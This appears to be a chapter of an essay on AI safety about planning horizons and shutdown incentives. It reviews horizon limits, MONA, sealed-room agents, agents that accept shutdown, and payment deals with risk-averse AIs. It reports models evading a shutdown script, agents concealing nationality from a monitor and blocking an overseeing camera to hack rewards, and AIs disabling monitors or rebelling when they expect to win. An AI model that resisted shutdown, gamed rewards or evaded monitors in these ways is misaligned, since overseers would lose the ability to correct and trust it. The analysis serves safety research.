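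Choices about money also don't show how far ahead a model looks during a task. The model may be repeating how people talk about money, or allowing for interest and inflation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also uses forced choices between two options, which it says separate preference from effort, attention and planning. Because the model answers with a single token, or unit of text, researchers can compare its answers across many prompts and alter its internal activity to see what changes them. The paper says that describing a model's behaviour properly also requires checking whether its discounting is stable across contexts. If a model discounts more steeply for deadlines than for savings, it has no single effective horizon to put into the removal formula.

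*Utility Engineering* also asked models to compare outcomes that would give an AI system more or less power. The models moderately favoured power gained without force, regardless of their general ability. More capable models tended to strongly oppose gaining power by physical force, though some did not. This is somewhat reassuring, because precautionary aggression usually requires force.

Less reassuringly, *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more opposed to having their strong preferences reversed. It described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model disliked each one. An agent that opposes such changes has a reason to protect its values from its developers, even if it doesn't mind being switched off. But according to the paper, its results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

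These results all come from questions about imagined outcomes, and a model may act differently when a task rewards force. In Payne's nuclear crisis simulations, for example, models newer than GPT-4o repeatedly chose to escalate, including one that was usually restrained until it faced a deadline. Payne varied the deadlines in the scenarios but not the models' training horizons, so the simulations cannot show whether longer-horizon training would make a language model more aggressive. A direct test would train copies of the same model over different horizons and give each the same chance to disable a rival that might threaten it later.

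## Limiting an AI agent's horizon as a safety measure

If a long horizon gives an agent reason to remove distant threats, developers could build AI agents that look less far ahead. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An agent gains much more by removing a threat if its horizon is long.
2. Developers can give an agent a short horizon, and it will then have little reason to remove threats.
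3. Many useful tasks are short, or people can divide them into short ones, so such agents would still be worth having.

The removal formula supports the first premise, because the removal value grows with the square of the horizon when the hazard is small. Suppose an AI agent earns one unit per step on a project of 1,000 steps, and at each step its developers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of shutting it down permanently. An agent that cares about the whole project and nothing later would give up about 48 units to rule out a shutdown. If ten agents did 100 steps each and cared only about their own parts, each would give up about half a unit.

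A short horizon gives less protection when the threat is close. An agent that expects a shutdown halfway through a 100-step task stands to lose 50 units, even if it doesn't care what happens after the task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to keep answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

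A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by giving a reason for the shutdown. The models were therefore probably trying to finish the list, not to prolong their existence, but even that small goal was enough to make them avoid a shutdown. An agent near its deadline may also gamble because it has little left to lose, so the second premise holds best for remote threats and for agents that are not desperate.

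### Tasks with limits on time and resources

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defends the third premise. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translation and engineering design, and sees no need for a single agent with open-ended goals. Bostrom and others had argued that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this is true only of goals with indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and greater intelligence would not change that. Any effort it spent on its own survival would slow translation, so developers who optimise for speed and cost would tend to remove such behaviour.

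Besides a short deadline, an agent needs a limit on the resources it may use. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an agent could pursue a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler describes AI systems as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

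Drexler argues that even large undertakings break down into bounded tasks. Consulting users, choosing components, monitoring quality and upgrading a service can each be a separate job with its own budget. On this view, a collection of services could offer nearly everything a general agent would.

This argument is more convincing for a company that wants a translation than for an investor who wants as much money as possible. The investor would have to direct the services, whereas an open-ended agent could look for opportunities by itself. Drexler warns that such an agent, given internet access and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts, might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. Despite this danger, plenty of people would still want an agent that makes money without supervision.

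In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judges that the services model fits today's reality quite well, although language models are very different from anything the report anticipated. Developers do sell language models as services, but the same model can also work as an agent on a long project, so the limits have to come from how people use and train it.

### An agent in a sealed room

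*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that would have no use for power in the outside world even if it knew everything. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

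Nothing the agent writes can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so disabling a distant enemy would gain the agent nothing. The agent does have a reason to persuade the operator to stay, because if 60 steps remain when the operator opens the door, it could lose up to 60 units of reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power inside the room. The time limit restricts how much power it can gain there, and it can seek that power only through text.

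The design also depends on what the agent believes about its reward. An agent might suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that someone could alter this number after the episode. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that tampers with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

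Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models of the world according to how much memory they need during an episode. A model needs extra memory to track how the agent's words change the outside world, but not to treat that world as unchanging until the door opens. They prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling permanently on harmless models approaches one as the penalty becomes more severe.

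The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. To support this assumption, Cohen and colleagues examined programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of learning tasks and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. This shows that researchers can test the assumption, but it falls far short of confirming it for an agent that models the whole world.

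A guarantee that holds only "eventually" is also weak, because the agent could do harm before then. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives only informal reasons to expect good behaviour in the meantime. The main one is that a human mentor chooses the actions in some early episodes, and the agent should soon learn from these that no reward comes after the door opens. Neither version is practical, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

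### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that people can run on current models. It aims to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, particularly when the hack takes several steps to set up.

Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts discounted later rewards, MONA uses a judgement by an overseer:

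1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. Training adds this approval to the immediate reward and adjusts the agent according to the sum. No reward from a later step affects the adjustment.

The agent has a discount factor of zero, but it can still learn to carry out long tasks because the overseer approves of actions that prepare for later ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. An agent that learns by ordinary methods also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under the removal formula, a MONA agent would gain nothing by disabling the overseer today to protect tomorrow's reward, though it could still gain by deceiving the overseer about today's action.

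The team compared the two methods in three environments. In the first two, the agents were versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and each task had two steps. The third, the camera test, used a simple agent on a grid and allowed longer plans.

| Test | Intended behaviour | Possible hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write thorough tests, then a program that passes them | Write correct tests that are too easy | High reward, but poor programs | Lower reward, but better programs |
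| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone | Hide the nationality in the summary | Agents hid the nationality and used it | Agents did not use it |
| Camera | Push one box into a hole | Block the camera and push in both boxes | Agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera | The agent did not block it |

In the loan test, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Agents trained by ordinary methods avoided the penalty by changing their tone. In one example, they described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but questioned the same finances when the applicant was English. When the team swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, these agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

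The camera test most closely resembles removing a threat. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to earn another reward. Each box adds one unit of reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that considers only the next step has no reason to start. As the team lengthened the horizon, agents became more likely to block the camera. This is direct evidence that a longer horizon can lead an agent to disable its overseer, though only in a small grid where the camera could not prevent this.

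### What the agents lost

MONA agents earned less of the reward that training measured in every experiment. In the programming experiment they lost nothing of value, because the extra reward came from easy tests. In the loan experiment, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, so they earned less because they followed the rule against using it.

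The loss in performance could be larger on tasks where the best strategy looks wrong to people. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo baffled expert observers with its 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, and they recognised only later how good it was. A MONA overseer who thought the move was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. They also prove that if the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from each point, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Neither theorem shows how well the agent does when the overseer is often mistaken.

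Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In the camera test, a longer horizon compensated for the overseer's poor foresight but made hacking more likely. When the overseer's judgement was noisy, a one-step agent often failed at the task, but some intermediate horizons still gave good results without hacking.

No general rule guides such tuning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 units, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a tempting path and ends up with −91.

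Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. They expected this advice to stop applying as systems became more capable. They also warned against training an agent to satisfy a weak monitor, which they compared to treating an infection with weak antibiotics. For example, an agent that sends out malicious software might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless compression looked useful to its overseer.

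### Long plans made of short steps

Giving an agent a shorter task reduces its reason to resist shutdown only if the agent also cares about a shorter period. If ten agents each do 100 steps of a 1,000-step project and care only about their own steps, they have little reason to resist shutdown. But if they all care about the whole project, each has nearly as much reason to protect it as a single long-lived agent would.

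Short-sighted agents can even cooperate on a longer scheme without a shared goal. In a further version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the case. Summaries with a hidden hint about nationality led to better decisions by the copy and so earned more approval, and the agent learned to include the hint. The agent still optimised only one step, but its approval for that step depended on the later result. MONA therefore works only if the overseer judges whether a plan looks good and not how it turned out, which rules out an easy and obvious way to automate the overseer's job.

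An agent might also stumble on a multi-step hack because each step happens to earn reward on its own. Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they consider it much less dangerous than an agent searching for such hacks.

Drexler answers the worry that AI systems will cooperate with one another by listing conditions that make collusion fragile. Collusion is harder among many systems with different histories and opposed roles, especially if each makes a single decision and retains no memory afterwards. Developers can arrange this by having varied systems criticise one another's answers. But Drexler also lists similarity among systems as a condition that helps collusion, so running thousands of copies of one model does not provide the variety needed.

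### Goals and harms beyond the horizon

The argument so far assumes that an agent's horizon is the one used in training, but a system's learned goals can outlast its training episodes. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise provide. A language model may already pursue a long-term goal as part of a "character" it acquired in other training, and one-step training would not necessarily erase that goal. Developers can reply that MONA at least avoids rewarding long schemes, which leaves fewer sources of long-term goals to look for.

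Even if the limit works, an agent that ignores the distant future also ignores the harm it does there. The agent in the sealed room earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a plan for a new medicine that looks excellent today but kills patients next year earns the same reward as a safe plan. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent, in a new episode, for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This may expose some mistakes, if people check the plan before acting on it.

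Punishments and rewards also fail to influence an agent when they come after its horizon. If an agent counts only the next ten steps, a fine or a promised reward at step 20 will not deter it from an attack that benefits it at step 5. An agent with a longer horizon would take both into account, which is how repeated interaction can sustain peace.

MONA can correct for this if the overseer foresees the harm and withholds approval. The agent is then about as careful as its overseer, but it may also be as aggressive. An overseer who favours striking potential enemies early would reward the agent for preparing to do so. MONA moves the long-term judgement from the agent to a person, and all the reasons given earlier for a patient party to attack apply to that person.

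### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

A developer that limits its agents' horizons may lose customers to one that does not. Buyers want agents that can take over long projects, and evaluators have started to measure this kind of work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, cites a benchmark that tests AI agents on research workflows across scientific fields. Drexler replies that people can divide such work into bounded tasks, and in many cases they can. But someone has to divide the work and check the pieces, and saving that effort is much of what the customer is paying for.

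A law could apply the same limit to every developer. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. They argue that an advanced system that seeks to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to deceive people who will at some point withhold that reward, or to remove them from control. They say the same holds for other agents that plan over long periods.

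The article proposes a ban instead of safety tests because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger of a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that plans far ahead has reason to behave well while people are deciding whether to release it. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but the same problem makes the ban hard to enforce. A regulator cannot determine a language model's horizon from the discount factor in its training code, and if tests cannot reveal the model's goals, they cannot show whether the law covers it.

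*Position* (2025) suggests regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously rather than the computing power used to train them. Inspectors could observe these sequences more easily than goals. Such a limit reduces an agent's opportunities to carry out a long plan, but it does not make the agent less patient.

### Agents that do not care how long they last

Thornley proposes keeping the horizon long and changing the agent's preferences instead. Under Thornley's shutdown theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to influence their shutdown. The theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes, and the proposal drops this assumption for outcomes in which the agent lasts for different lengths of time. The agent prefers a good ten-period life to a bad one, and a good thousand-period life to a bad one, but has no preference between a ten-period life and a thousand-period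 life.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if it comes with a penny, but someone with no preference between two careers may still have none after one employer adds a penny to the salary. Similarly, Thornley's agent would not come to prefer a long life to a short one if the long life were made slightly better.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley argues that an agent with preferences only between lives of the same length will, under some further conditions, maximise its expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of lives of different lengths. Suppose an agent has equal chances of lasting 10 or 1,000 periods and earns one unit per period. It can give up 5 units to remove a threat and make the longer life certain. Doing so would raise its expected total from 505 to 995 units,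 but an agent of the kind Thornley describes would decline, because it ignores the change in probabilities and would have 5 fewer units in a life of either length.

| | Total if it lasts 10 periods | Total if it lasts 1,000 periods | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the threat alone | 10 | 1,000 | 505 |
| Remove the threat | 5 | 995 | 995 |

An ordinary agent removes the threat and gains 490 units in expectation. Thornley's agent compares the two choices at each length. Removing the threat would make it 5 units worse off at both lengths, so it leaves the threat alone. A longer horizon does not change this, because the loss is the same at every length.

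Thornley and four co-authors tested a way to train such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). Their reward function gives an agent less reward for repeating a run length it has already chosen, which encourages it to vary how long it runs. Agents in grid worlds learned to pursue their goals well at each length and to choose between lengths partly at random. These agents were far simpler than a language model that could recognise and resist a shutdown.

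The proposal protects only against attacks made to prolong the agent's life. If the neighbour took half the agent's income each period instead of destroying it, removing the neighbour would improve a life of any given length, so the agent would still have a reason to attack. Developers would also have to decide what counts as the end of the agent's life. If every form of destruction counts, a delivery robot will not give up anything to avoid being crushed by a lorry. If only shutdown by its developers counts, the robot will protect itself but will also have a reason to disable anyone else who might destroy it.

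Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that researchers need to know how common resistance to shutdown is before they can judge whether that loss is justified.

### Making conflict a poor bargain

An agent that wants to survive may still keep the peace if it has enough to lose. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of doing so. Whether such a system attacks depends on the value it expects from cooperation, compared with the values of winning and losing a conflict. It attacks when its chance of winning is above

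(value of cooperation − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of losing).

Suppose losing is worth nothing to the AI, winning is worth 1,000 units and cooperation is worth 10. The AI attacks if its chance of winning is above 1 per cent. Raising the value of cooperation to 400 would raise this threshold to 40 per cent, but might take a great deal of resources. Shulman also suggests building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. If the AI has no use for more than 20 units, winning is worth only 20, and if cooperation is worth 19, the AI attacks only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent.

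Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops this idea in detail. It recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before, and then paying them to cooperate. Its suggested utility for an AI with total wealth w, including the present value of its future pay, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means greater aversion to risk. With α = 0.01, an AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

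Suppose the AI sees a 50 per cent chance that a rebellion would succeed and bring it almost unlimited wealth. If it fails, the AI gets nothing. If it cooperates, it sees a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want nearly all the world's resources before it cooperated on those terms. The risk-averse AI already gets almost the maximum utility of one from a few hundred dollars, so an offer x is enough when

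0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Forethought puts the smallest such offer at about $394. The same calculation gives the offers for other beliefs.

| Chance of payment, in the AI's view | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Smallest offer, α = 0.01 | Smallest offer, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $70 | $0.7 million |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $0.8 million |
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.9 million |
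| 91% | 90% | $451 | $4.5 million |
| 90% | 95% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

A deal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win, which rules out deals with a system that is nearly certain it would win. Forethought therefore proposes paying earlier, less confident systems to reveal any hidden goals and to help make their successors safe.

These deals cost less when the AI is more patient. An AI that discounts future pay by 10 per cent a year values a wage of about 10 cents a day at $394. For the wage to be worth the same to an AI that discounts by 1 per cent a year, it would only have to be about one cent a day, while at 10 per cent a day it would have to be about $39. A longer horizon barely increases the appeal of victory here, because the AI's utility is already close to its ceiling. Developers who shorten an agent's horizon would therefore have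 to pay it more to cooperate.

Too much risk aversion can also make an AI steal rather than cooperate. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals. High pay can make the AI go to great lengths to remove small risks, as with other agents close to a ceiling on utility. Forethought suggests paying many times the minimum, to allow for mistakes about what the AI wants. An AI with α = 0.01 and $3,940, ten times the minimum, would spend about $2,560 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. It might also quietly disable a monitor if it were sure of success.

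Outsiders could also try to hire the AI. Forethought replies that an AI would often suspect such an offer of being a test, and would trust its developers' record of payment more than a stranger's promise. Developers may find it difficult to build that record, because they control nearly everything an AI sees and many people will make AIs false offers. Forethought suggests public commitments, legal trusts and channels in which nobody makes false offers.

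A promise of payment is hardest to believe when people cannot evaluate the work for years, as with research on making later AIs safe. For a payment five years away, the $394 rises to about $633. By then people may have built safe and powerful AIs with the first AI's help, and may no longer need to pay it. They are like Fearon's rising state, which promises to be generous once it is stronger. A risk-averse AI can still accept a promise it doubts, as long as it doubts even more that a rebellion would succeed.
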